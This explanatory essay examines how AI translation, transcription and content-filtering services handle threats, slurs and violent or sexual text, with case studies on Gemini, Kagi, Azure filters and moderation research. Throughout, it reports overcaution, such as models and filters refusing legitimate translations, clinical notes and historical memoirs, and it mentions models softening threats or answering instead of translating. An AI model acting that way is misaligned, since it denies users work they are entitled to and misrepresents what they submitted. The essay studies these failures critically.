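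A third approach is to ask whether the translator is helping somebody do wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin define complicity as knowingly contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. The helper doesn't have to want the wrong to happen, although sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the complicity worse. How serious the complicity is also depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes, and whether the helper acts freely and knows, or ought to know, what is going on.

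| | The lawyer wants the witness's statement in English | The neighbour wants his text message in English |
|---|---|---|
| Who composes the English words? | The translator | The translator |
| Whose threat is it? | The neighbour's | The neighbour's |
| Is the threat used or mentioned? | Mentioned | Used |
| Does the translation contribute to a wrong? | No, it helps a lawyer deal with one | Yes, because the tenant can't read Portuguese |
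| Is the translator complicit? | No | Yes, if the translator knows or ought to know |

The sentence is identical in both cases and so are Goffman's roles, so a translator can't use the roles to decide whether to translate it. They do show that translating a threat is different from making one. The answers differ in the last three rows, which depend on who is asking and why.

A quoted threat threatens nobody, so the distinction between using words and mentioning them helps with threats. It helps less with instructions, because a recipe for explosives still works when it is quoted. This may be why Chu and colleagues' example of weapons manuals is so persuasive, and why their conclusion doesn't carry over to the threats and insults that make up much of the abuse people need translated.

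Lepora and Goodin also help explain why refusing can seem right even when it achieves nothing. On their account, a helper can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened anyway. OpenAI defends translation partly by saying that other tools would do it, which is an argument about how much harm the assistant adds. A human translator might accept that argument and still not want to be the one who writes the neighbour's threat in English.

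But complicity is not always a decisive reason to refuse. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong is sometimes right because of the good it does. If the neighbour, during his own trial, turns to the tenant and shouts "I will kill you" in Portuguese, the interpreter has to repeat it in English, in the first person. The interpreter then passes the threat on to the tenant, but also to the judge, who can have the neighbour removed and the tenant protected. Keeping quiet to spare the tenant a fright would leave him in danger.

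### What happened to Tarek Mehanna

Chu and colleagues add that translators can face prosecution for handling extremist content. Their example is Tarek Mehanna, an American who went to prison, but his case involved more than translation.

In 2004 Mehanna flew to Yemen with a friend to look for a terrorist training camp, found none and came home. The following year he began translating Arabic material into English for At-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes al-Qaeda books and videos, including one that urged its audience to join the jihad in Iraq. Prosecutors called one book in the case a terrorist "training manual". According to *Applying the Holder Standard*, its advice included going to fight, getting fit and learning to swim.

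Prosecutors brought seven charges:

- Three were for giving, trying to give or conspiring to give "material support" to al-Qaeda or to a conspiracy to kill people abroad. The government based these on the Yemen trip and, as an alternative, on the translations.
- One was for conspiring to kill people abroad, and rested on the Yemen trip alone.
- Three were for false statements to federal investigators, or for conspiring to make them.

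The trial judge told the jury that people who promote a terrorist organisation's goals entirely independently do not commit the material-support offence. To convict Mehanna over the translations, jurors had to find that he had worked in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. The government presented evidence about his contacts. The government said a site administrator had told him al-Qaeda wanted one message translated, and had sent him another video before its release and ordered him not to show it to anyone.

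The jury convicted him on all counts without saying which basis it had accepted for the material-support charges. His longest sentence, 210 months, was for the conspiracy to kill. The sentences for material support were 180 months each and ran at the same time.

The appeal court upheld the convictions in 2013 without relying on the translations. Judge Selya (2013) explained in *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* that a verdict with two possible factual bases stands if the evidence for either is sufficient. The court found ample evidence about Yemen, so it had "no occasion to examine the factual sufficiency" of the translation theory.

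The court did approve the trial judge's jury instructions on coordination. It also rejected Mehanna's argument that the law required him to have a direct link to al-Qaeda. Lawyers disagreed about how much this settled. The legal site Just Security concluded that the case would not become the important free-speech precedent many had expected, while Margulies (2013), in *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, thought it gave more guidance.

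The legal test the jury had to apply in Mehanna's case was about his relationship with al-Qaeda, so the case doesn't show that translating extremist text is a crime in itself. Somebody who translated the same videos for the FBI, or for a history of al-Qaeda, would not have met that test. A company's legal duties when its software does the translating are a separate question.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

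When a freelance translator refuses a text, the client can try another translator with different views, but a developer that trains a model to refuse decides for everyone who uses it. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant to translate a threat, and 200 of them intend to send it. A model that always refused would turn away 9,800 people with honest reasons in order to hinder 200.

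An assistant is also faster and more private than a human translator, which helps the abuser. To use a human translator, the neighbour would have to show his messages to someone who might recognise his name, ask questions or go to the police. The embarrassment and risk probably stop some people before any translator has to refuse. An assistant could translate forty threats in a few minutes without anyone else reading them. Chu and colleagues could develop this point further, because it is a reason to worry about machines that doesn't depend on what IAPTI requires.

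Human translators also usually know more than a model about why the client wants the translation. A freelancer has the client's name, a billing address and often a phone number. A model often has only the text, so to follow a rule about purpose it has to guess the purpose from the content, and it will refuse the lawyer as readily as the neighbour if both submit the same text.

In California, interpreters who are unsure of a word can also consult a dictionary or a colleague, ask for a recess, or tell the judge about their doubts. An AI assistant normally answers within seconds and has only the user to consult. It can ask the user what a phrase refers to, or translate the phrase and add a marked note that it has a second meaning. Both are closer to what an interpreter would do than refusing or quietly choosing a milder word.

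Finally, the right to withdraw depends on somebody else being able to take over. Under NCIHC's draft, interpreters who cannot stay objective should normally hand over to someone else, but if no one is available, they have "an ethical obligation to continue" and to be as unbiased as they can until a replacement arrives. An assistant is in the same position when the person who receives a threat has no other translator.

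## What happens when a translation or transcription product runs on a general model?

A product with one box for the original text and another for the translation may run on the same kind of model as an assistant, even though it looks like a single-purpose tool. If so, it may have unadvertised abilities, such as answering questions, and it may refuse to process some texts even though the company that built it never decided to refuse anything.

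OpenAI's argument about simpler tools and the lawyer's check for softened threats both depend on the other translator being a classic one, and it is becoming harder to tell whether that is the case.

### Google Translate

On 12 December 2025 Google began using Gemini, the family of models behind its assistant, to translate text in Google Translate. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) presents the change as an improvement in quality, mainly for idioms, slang and local expressions. The change started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages.

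Better handling of idioms also helps with threats. A word-for-word translation of "you'll be sleeping with the fishes" may not sound like a threat, but a model that knows the expression can warn the reader.

Google Translate lets people choose between models. According to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*, "Advanced" is the default but works only in some languages. The alternative, first called "Fast", is now called "Classic". Two people who paste the same threat into the app may therefore get translations from different kinds of model, even if neither has ever opened the model setting.

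*People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (Android Authority, February 2026) reported that the Advanced mode sometimes answered a text instead of translating it, while the Classic mode did not. Google had not commented by then, and it does not appear to have announced a fix since.

Later that month, Google made answering questions an official feature. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announced an "understand" button, which explains the alternatives the app suggests, and an "ask" button, which takes follow-up questions. The announcement doesn't mention the earlier reports. The trade publication Slator called the result "a more assistant-like experience" in *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026).

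The buttons are a sensible way to offer this, because someone who taps "ask" knows that the reply comes from the software.

Gemini has since spread further through Google Translate. In September 2026 the Japanese technology blogger 石井 found the new mode on Android phones in Japan, with Classic still available (*日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, 2026). On 2 December Google began adding Gemini 4 Live Translate, a model for live speech, to the app. Google announced it alongside a sister model for voice chats with the Gemini assistant (KBY Technologies, *Gemini 4 Live Translate Arrives in Google Translate*).

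None of these accounts describes the Advanced mode refusing or softening a harmful text. It answers questions, so it has kept some of a general model's abilities, but it may not have kept the refusals. Anyone with the app can check by running the same threats and slurs through both modes and comparing the results.

### Kagi Translate

There is better evidence of refusals at Kagi, a small American company that sells an ad-free search engine. Kagi launched Kagi Translate in November 2024 and described it as a combination of language models with a step that selects among their outputs (Kagi, 2024).

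WinBuzzer's *Kagi Translate Goes Viral with “LinkedIn Speak” As Output Language* (2026) explains that the service sends the user's text to a large language model, along with a prompt specific to the language chosen from the menu. The service also accepts almost anything else as a target "language", including a style of writing. In March 2026 Kagi added "LinkedIn Speak", a parody of how people write on the professional network LinkedIn. It turned "I hope you die early" into "Wishing you a swift transition to your next chapter."

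People who choose LinkedIn Speak know the output is a joke. But the example shows how easily a general model can turn a death wish into a polite remark, and the lawyer in Leeds needs a translator that never does this unless asked.

Other users got no translation. One pasted in a Finnish version of an old internet joke in which a self-described elite soldier threatens the reader at absurd length. The service returned a stock apology, then a blunter refusal when the user deleted one of the opening sentences. A second user got the same result, and found that the service did not translate the English version of the joke into Finnish but did translate it into Russian.

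Another user had trouble with erotic Japanese text, though small changes that didn't affect the meaning usually solved the problem. A deliberate content policy would be unlikely to depend on the target language or on trivial changes in wording.

In response to the complaint about erotic text, Kagi said it already knew of the problem and was working on a solution. It said the service runs on language models and that many of them are, unfortunately, censored. So Kagi saw the refusals as a defect in the models rather than its own rule.

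In another report, a user entered a dataset line that asked for sexual fiction about minors. The main translation appeared, but the features that suggest alternative translations and analyse the text refused. The user guessed that these features ran on a different model. A model that took the line as a request to itself would be right to refuse it. But as a text to translate, the line contained no such material, only a request for it.

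One commenter quoted by WinBuzzer called the model behind the service uncensored. That is hard to reconcile with the refusals, unless the commenter and the people who complained were using different models. The service runs several models behind one text box, so users can't tell which one they are judging.

Kagi has kept working on such faults. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists, among dozens of improvements and fixes for 5 November 2026, "The translated audio refuses to voice vulgarities" and "Translate summarizes instead of translates". The second fault would be unusual in a classic translator, because it was never trained to summarise.

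A developer in Kagi's position can't undo the safety training of another company's model. It can reword its prompt, switch to another model, or send only the refused texts to a second model. The last option suits a service that already compares outputs, but it works only when the software recognises a refusal. If a model softens a threat instead of refusing to translate it, the service might even choose that translation because it reads smoothly.

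### Three ways to build a translator

Kagi's approach, a general model with a prompt, is one of three main designs. A company can also train a general model further on translations, or use a model trained only to translate.

| Design | What the user or developer can give it | Where refusals can come from |
|---|---|---|
| General model with a prompt | Text and any instruction | The model's safety training |
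| General model further trained for translation | Varies; Google's takes text and sample translations | Any safety training that survives the further training |
| Model trained only for translation | Text, and sometimes settings | Almost nowhere, since its training pairs contain very few refusals |

A prompt is the quickest way to start and gives the most control over the result. The developer may also receive information that a classic translator doesn't provide. Workato, which makes office automation software, sells a translation step built on Gemini. According to Workato's *Google Gemini*, this step returns the model's reply with ratings of how likely the text is to contain sexual material or hate speech. A developer could use those ratings to warn readers about an upsetting message while still showing it in full.

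Google sells both of the other designs to developers through Google Cloud. It describes its older neural translation model as the fastest and recommends its Translation LLM for the highest quality. The Translation LLM is a large language model powered by Gemini and further trained for translation. Google says it responds twice as fast as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model.

The Translation LLM takes no instructions, only the text to be translated and pairs of sample translations. Long_Peng, a developer on Google's help forum, found no way to tell it to leave technical jargon untranslated. The same restriction prevents a user from asking it to make a threat more frightening while translating it.

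Removing the place where users type instructions doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Google Translate's Advanced mode had only a text box, but it still began answering users. A model that never learned to hold a conversation is safer in this respect than one that has learned to but isn't supposed to.

Google Cloud compares its translation models by quality, speed and the ways a developer can customise them. It doesn't say how the Translation LLM handles threats, slurs or instructions for making weapons, so a developer who needs to know will have to test the model.

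### Translation training and refusals

Researchers have measured how further training for translation affects refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Conference on Machine Translation, studied ways to find abusive posts in 17 languages. Many languages lack good software for detecting abuse, so a website may translate posts into English and run an English classifier on the result. This works only if the translation software doesn't refuse to translate abuse.

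Translating posts into English before classifying them can work well. In 13 of the 16 languages where the researchers made the comparison, the best combination of a translator and an English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier working in the original language. They scored each system by the chance that it would rate a random abusive post above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Translating first raised the score from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.69 to 0.79 in Portuguese.

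Those figures make translation look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers picked the best combinations after seeing the results, and there were many more to pick from when a translator was involved. When they used the same classifier throughout, translating first still did better in 12 of the 16 languages.

To study refusals, they took Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model that Maskey and colleagues also tested, and made a second version by training it further on an existing collection of translation examples. They gave both versions the same posts and used a separate model to estimate the probability that each output was a refusal. They then calculated:

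refusal rate = *r* / *N*

*N* is the number of posts, and *r* is the number of outputs with an estimated probability of refusal above 0.95. The high cutoff was meant to avoid mistaking translations for refusals.

The further training lowered the refusal rate in every language. The original model refused Thai posts most often. The researchers plotted its refusal rates on a scale running to 20% for Thai, to 5% for eight languages, including Spanish, Hindi and German, and to 0.3% for the other eight, including Arabic and Ukrainian. The posts came from different collections, so the Thai result may reflect the posts more than the language.

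People then checked a sample of the supposed refusals in five languages. All of the Thai and German ones were real, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic, so real refusals in Arabic were even rarer than the automatic count showed. The retrained model had produced a valid translation of every post in the sample.

This fits Maskey and colleagues' finding that, inside this model, wrongly refused translation requests look much like fulfilled ones. Modest training may be enough to move a request from one group to the other.

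The retraining improved abuse detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text online. Bell and colleagues warn that it can make detection worse in languages with little. Amharic had the least, with about 280,000 documents in the web collection they used for comparison, while Russian had more than 600 million. The best Amharic result, 0.99, came from the model without the extra training.

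It is hard to say how much worse abuse detection gets. In Hebrew and five Indian languages, even the best systems that translated first scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, so a gain or loss at that level means little. Still, a website that retrained its translator to stop refusals in German could end up worse at finding abuse in Amharic, and it might not notice unless it had people who read Amharic.

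The study doesn't show whether the retrained model softened what it translated. Better detection is encouraging, because an English classifier is more likely to miss a softened insult, but it can also miss one that was simply mistranslated. The researchers also didn't test whether the model would still refuse requests to write abuse. That matters mainly for products that take instructions as well as text to translate.

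The translation examples were ordinary training material, and training on them reduced refusals while improving translation in many languages. A company could therefore remove many of a model's refusals just by trying to make it a better translator. This is welcome for abusive posts that moderators need to read. The study didn't cover bomb manuals, so a company that retrains a model this way ought to check how the model handles them.

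### One job under two policies

The company that hosts a model may apply its own rules in addition to the model's. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, alongside its own translation, transcription and text-recognition services. The same job can fall under different rules depending on which service a developer picks.

Microsoft applies default safety policies to the OpenAI models. A content classifier checks a model's input and output for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates at medium severity or above. The developer's software then receives an error that names the category. Developers can change these settings.

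Microsoft makes one exception, for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. It says only that Whisper "uses different safety configurations".

| Job | Microsoft's own service, by default | OpenAI model on Azure, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Leaves swear words in | Blocks text rated medium or above |
| Text recognition | Returns the words as read | Blocks text rated medium or above |
| Transcription | Masks swear words | Whisper: exempt from the standard policies |
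| Transcription | Masks swear words | Newer transcription models: probably blocks text rated medium or above |

The difference is clear for translation and text recognition. For example, Microsoft runs both a text-recognition service and an OpenAI model that can read images. If the lawyer's software sends a photograph of the witness statement to the text-recognition service, she gets back all the text on the page, including the threat and the slur. If it sends the same photograph to the OpenAI model, the classifier checks the text and may block it.

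It is less clear how Microsoft's default policies apply to transcription. Microsoft doesn't name the transcription models OpenAI has released since Whisper, such as GPT-4o Transcribe, but the policies cover "all models" except Whisper and set the same medium threshold for audio models as for text. Read literally, that includes the newer transcription models, so Whisper could transcribe a recording of the threat while a newer model returns an error.

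Microsoft doesn't explain the exception. One possible reason is that Whisper only turns speech into text, so a harmful sentence in the transcript should have come from the speaker. That would be a good reason to exempt every transcription model, whatever its age. However, Whisper has sometimes added violent sentences that nobody spoke, which weakens the argument.

A general model that transcribes carries one extra risk, because it may have learned to follow instructions and could follow instructions in the recording. Microsoft's default policies include a check for inputs that try to override a model's rules, and it makes sense to run that check on this kind of transcriber. Blocking violent words is different, because the police officer who records the witness needs them in the transcript, whichever model produces it.

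Developers could easily overlook the change. Suppose a company that transcribes police interviews switches from Whisper to a newer, more accurate model. If the default filter policies apply to the newer model, some interviews about violent crimes may start to return errors. The company would have to work out that the filter was the cause and then change the filter's settings.

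## What can a filter around the model do, and who sets it?

A developer can loosen a content classifier without retraining the model, because the classifier is separate software. The classifier can only pass, label or block text, while the model can refuse, soften a threat or add a comment.

### From the request to the error message

Suppose the lawyer's software sends the witness statement to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud and asks for a translation. With the default settings, four things happen:

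1. Classifiers rate the Portuguese text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Each rating is safe, low, medium or high.
2. If any rating is medium or high, the software receives an error and no translation.
3. Otherwise, the model translates the statement.
4. The classifiers rate the English version in the same way, and the service withholds it if any rating is medium or high.

The same content therefore has to pass both checks, first in the source text and then in the translation. A request for a story about a murder is usually milder than the story, but a translation request already contains everything that the translation will. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless texts, the two together block between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they wrongly block the same texts.

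Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in others. If a model translated a Ukrainian statement into English, the filter would check both versions. Ukrainian isn't one of the eight languages, so the two checks could easily disagree.

Microsoft's published definitions of its severity levels treat quotation unevenly. A slur in a dictionary, a research paper or a direct quotation in the media counts as low for hate, so it passes. Accounts of personal experiences of violence are also rated low. But threats count as medium for violence, and so do texts that mention a well-known mass shooting, a terrorist group, or the Holocaust or another genocide as history, even if they don't approve of the genocide.

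The default, read literally, would block the translation of a museum label about the Holocaust. The filter could rate the witness's account of her neighbour's threat as low, because it describes a personal experience, or as medium, because it contains a threat. For sexual content, the highest level includes any "explicit or potential reference to underage sex", which could cover a survivor's statement about childhood abuse, however carefully she worded it.

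### Who can change the settings

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can change the filter's thresholds separately for input and output. A company that transcribes police interviews could set both to block only high-severity text, and could add its own list of forbidden words.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off or to have them label text without blocking it. Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers", and says it is currently impossible to become one. A transcription company that isn't already a managed customer therefore can't get full control of the filters.

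Even moving the threshold can go wrong, because the labels in Microsoft's newer guide are reversed. The guide labels the setting that flags everything from low severity upwards "least restrictive" and the setting that flags only the most severe text "most restrictive". A developer who wanted to block less text and trusted these labels would choose the setting that blocks more.

By contrast, Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters in the Gemini API, through which developers use Gemini, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google's reason is "the model's inherent safety", so it expects the model's training to handle most of what the filters used to block.

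| | OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Default for adjustable filters | Block medium severity and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Can a developer move the threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a developer switch the filters off? | Only with Microsoft's approval | Yes |
| Can a developer get ratings without blocking? | Only with Microsoft's approval | Yes, though Google Cloud restricts this |

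Google keeps some protections on regardless of the settings a developer chooses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as harms they cover. Another fixed filter blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national identity numbers. This filter is a poor fit for text recognition, where reading such numbers off a form is often the whole task, though it makes sense for a model that answers questions from strangers.

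The Gemini API's adjustable filters, which developers can turn on, block text according to how likely it is to be harmful, regardless of how serious the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second worse. Google Cloud sells the same models, but its default method scores both probability and severity and blocks a text if either score reaches the threshold.

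At the strictest setting, a filter can block even mild content. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a prompt tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks the answer as harassment.

### The memoir of an Ottoman prisoner

The best study of how Gemini's older filters affected translation is *LLMs for Translation* (2025), by Stanford researcher Merve Tekgürler. It covers Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

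Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject, was captured during a war in the late 17th century and spent 11 years as a prisoner of the Austrians. His memoirs, finished in 1724, describe battles, beatings, murders and love affairs. Tekgürler sent the text to Gemini one sentence at a time, using sample code from Google that presented translation as a basic use of the model. Tekgürler then sent every untranslated sentence again.

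Ottoman Turkish is difficult for software because it is extinct and little of it is online. To check whether this explained the gaps, Tekgürler repeated the test with a German translation of the same book.

| | Ottoman Turkish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences sent | 755 | 1,699 |
| Untranslated after the first attempt | 208 | 363 |
| Untranslated after the second attempt | 174 (23%) | 327 (19%) |
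| Of these, flagged for harassment | 130 | 184 |
| Of these, flagged as sexually explicit | 50 | 138 |

The flags overlap because a sentence could trigger several categories at once. The rates for the two languages are similar, which suggests that the filter was reacting mainly to the story. Flags for sexual content clustered around Osman's relationship with an Austrian noblewoman, and combined flags for hate, danger and harassment were more common around his capture and escape.

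In one case, the filter wrongly blocked a sentence describing how Osman's captors took him to a blacksmith's workshop to shackle him. It was the only Ottoman sentence that triggered all four categories, including sexual content. Tekgürler traces the sexual flag to the word *kerhâne*, which meant a workshop in Ottoman Turkish and means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filters off, Gemini correctly translated it as "forge", so the filter had blocked a sentence the model could interpret correctly.

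Another sentence describes Austrian officers who shot some of their own soldiers to stop them from murdering Muslims. The filter rated its severity as low for both harassment (0.282) and hate speech (0.357) on a scale from 0 to 1. It blocked the sentence anyway because its confidence in both ratings was above 60%, but high confidence that a line is slightly harmful is a poor reason to remove it from a war memoir.

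One passage stayed blocked even with the adjustable filters off. It places a 15-year-old girl in a sexual situation, and Gemini translated it once Tekgürler changed the girl's age to 20. Tekgürler then wrote a test sentence in Turkish in which a 15-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted. Gemini did not translate that sentence either. There are good reasons for child protection rules to be strict about the first passage, but the test sentence is something a victim might tell the police.

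Because Google has changed the default, the filters that blocked most of those sentences no longer apply when somebody translates the memoir with a current Gemini model and leaves the settings alone. The results therefore can't show what Gemini does now.

The fixed protections or the model's own refusals could still cause gaps. The girl's one-sentence report of an assault would be the first thing to retest, because something other than the adjustable filters blocked it.

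### Blocked therapy notes

Microsoft's filters are still on by default, and customers complain about them on its help forum. The complaints describe what customers say happened to them, but they don't show how often it happens.

The most detailed account comes from the developer of a transcription product for doctors. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, wrote that the product worked well until the company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists. The self-harm filter then blocked transcripts of therapy sessions and routine notes such as "no self-injury intentions" and "patient reports past suicidal ideation". Psychiatrists have to record whether a patient reports or denies such thoughts. Müller had already loosened the filters as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exemption, without any visible result.

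Under Microsoft's definitions, personal experiences of self-harm, including seeking professional help, are low severity, so a note about a patient's past thoughts should pass at the default setting. If Müller's account is right, the written policy allows these notes and the classifier misclassifies them, so rewriting the policy wouldn't help.

A moderator on Microsoft's staff replied that the filters are deliberately conservative about self-harm and can't inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. The moderator suggested using a single-purpose tool, Azure Speech, to transcribe the session, then having the clinician review the transcript and sending only approved or redacted parts to the general OpenAI model.

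Developers can also mistake a model's refusal for the filter's. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported refusals of ordinary requests, such as booking a medical appointment, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their most lenient settings. The service replied with an apology. Microsoft's filter normally returns an error code, so the apology probably came from the model, in which case no filter setting would remove it.

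*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* used GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud to find out which emergency patients had been in jail. The filter blocked only 3 of 200 doctors' notes (1.5%), and the researchers left those notes out. But notes that mention violence or self-harm are more likely to be blocked, and they may differ from the others in the ways that researchers want to study.

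### Nine correct blocks and 500 wrong ones

A filter that seems accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. In an invented example, a company processes 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 are objectionable. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, so it blocks 9 objectionable transcripts and about 500 acceptable ones.

The filter correctly blocks 9 transcripts and wrongly blocks about 500, which is 5% of the 9,990 it should allow. So fewer than 2% of the roughly 509 blocks are correct.

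The general formula is:

share of blocks that are correct = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*)

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all texts that are objectionable. The filter catches a share *c* of those texts and wrongly blocks a share *w* of the others. In the table, *c* is 90%, *w* is 5%, and only the base rate varies.

| Objectionable texts among 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
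|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 270 | 243 | 487 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The same filter can therefore help sort posts that people have reported but be nearly useless on a hospital's dictation. In the first row, it would have to block fewer than one harmless transcript in a thousand for half of its blocks to be correct.

The invented error rates are realistic. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, asked seven language models to find rude, intolerant and threatening posts on the social network Bluesky. Where the human judges all agreed, the models caught 72% to 98% of the bad posts and wrongly flagged 0% to 9% of the acceptable ones. The hosting companies' filters rejected some posts, so those posts never got a verdict. The researchers counted each rejection as a "yes", but a real moderator would have lost the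 model's help on just the posts that needed checking.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also measured the effect of the base rate directly, by comparing several models' judgements with thousands of Bluesky posts labelled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% were harmful. Gemini 3.5, the best model on that sample, found 67% of the harmful posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Of the posts GPT-5.6 flagged, 31% were harmful. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were harmful, both models were right in nearly nine of ten cases.

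From those numbers, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless random posts. If it did as well on the 10,000 transcripts, it would correctly block about 7 and wrongly block about 150. That is far fewer than 500, but still more than 20 wrong blocks for every correct one. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 27 harmful posts.

Filters also wrongly block some kinds of text more often than others. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They blocked too many replies to hate speech and too many slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and they missed hatred expressed without slurs. A statement in which a victim repeats a racial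 slur resembles the texts the services wrongly blocked. The researchers asked the companies for better guidance on setting thresholds.

Length makes wrong blocks more likely too. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one passage in a thousand and rejects the whole document if it flags any of them. The chance of rejecting a harmless document with *n* passages is then:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a one-page letter with ten passages, that is about 1%. For a document with 1,024 passages, it is 64%.

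Something similar happened in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a test that used ordinary encyclopedia text. The Chinese company Z.ai rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 article abstracts, and Moonshot, also Chinese, rejected most of them. Z.ai accepted shorter prompts, while Moonshot also rejected those with 512 abstracts and accepted only smaller ones. The error messages did not identify the offending passage, so the researchers had to search for Moonshot's triggers by repeatedly cutting the prompt in half, which took 105 requests. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent, blocking one prompt ten times in a row after passing it twice. Anyone having a long court transcript translated would do better to send it in short pieces and keep a record of those that fail.

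A developer can also get a different filter by switching models. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), which tests models on puzzles hidden in stories, the filter around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 blocked 585 of 600 attempts. Filtering blocked 206 attempts for the earlier Fable 5 and wasn't a problem for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no blocked attempts. Fable 5.1 did very well on the few puzzles that reached it, so its result mostly reflects the filter rather than the model.

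### Filters that follow a customer's own policy

Most classifiers are trained on thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. They learn to imitate those decisions without being given the policy. A company that transcribes therapy sessions can adjust such a classifier's threshold for flagging text, but it can't instruct the classifier to accept a psychiatrist's notes.

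OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that takes a written policy and a text from a developer and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. It returns a verdict with its reasoning, and the developer decides what to do with the result. The therapy company could write: "Allow clinical observations about suicide. Flag text in which someone encourages a patient to commit it." The developer can change the rule by editing a sentence, whereas an ordinary classifier would need to be retrained on new examples. Anyone can download and run the model.

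Detailed policies do help. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and made the verdicts more accurate. Processing the longer policy took little extra time. Gemma 4, one of the models, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with the short one.

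Some classifiers don't follow the policy they receive. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built for safety checks, did much worse on the random posts than the general model it was based on, and it still did worse when given Bluesky's full policy. *LPG* (2026) warns that models that reason freely tend to skim a custom policy and rely instead on what they learned about safety in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly found that image filters often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed rule. A developer who writes an exception for witness statements should therefore test whether the filter applies it to them.

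OpenAI names two other limits of classifiers that reason from a policy. They can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and their reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses a small, fast classifier to pick out texts that might be relevant. A slower model then checks those texts against the detailed policy. In some launches, as much as 16% of the computing power went to safety reasoning.

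In the invented example, a second check could greatly reduce the number of wrong blocks. The first filter flags 9 objectionable transcripts and about 500 harmless ones. If the slower model confirms 90% of the objectionable ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones, about 8 correct blocks and 25 wrong ones remain, so about a quarter of the blocks are correct. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because different models often misclassify the same texts.

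### Is safety a property of the model?

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences against misuse outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output. The best defences against phishing, for example, are email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. If the neighbour has his threats translated, the equivalent place would be the tenant's messaging app, where the tenant can block him and save the messages for the police.

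This supports monitoring accounts more than filtering single texts. A content filter is outside the model, but it usually has no more information about the user's purpose than the model does. In Osman Agha's case, the filter did worse than the model because it misclassified a workshop as a brothel. The product layer can add an account's history, or a developer's knowledge that all its users are psychiatrists, but a filter with default settings uses neither.

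Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as material that a model could recognise as wrong in itself. They corrected this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They now accept that many companies refuse all requests for nude images, because users lose fairly little as a result, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

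So the answer depends on both the missing context and the harm each kind of mistake would do. That harm is different for a threat than for a weapons manual.

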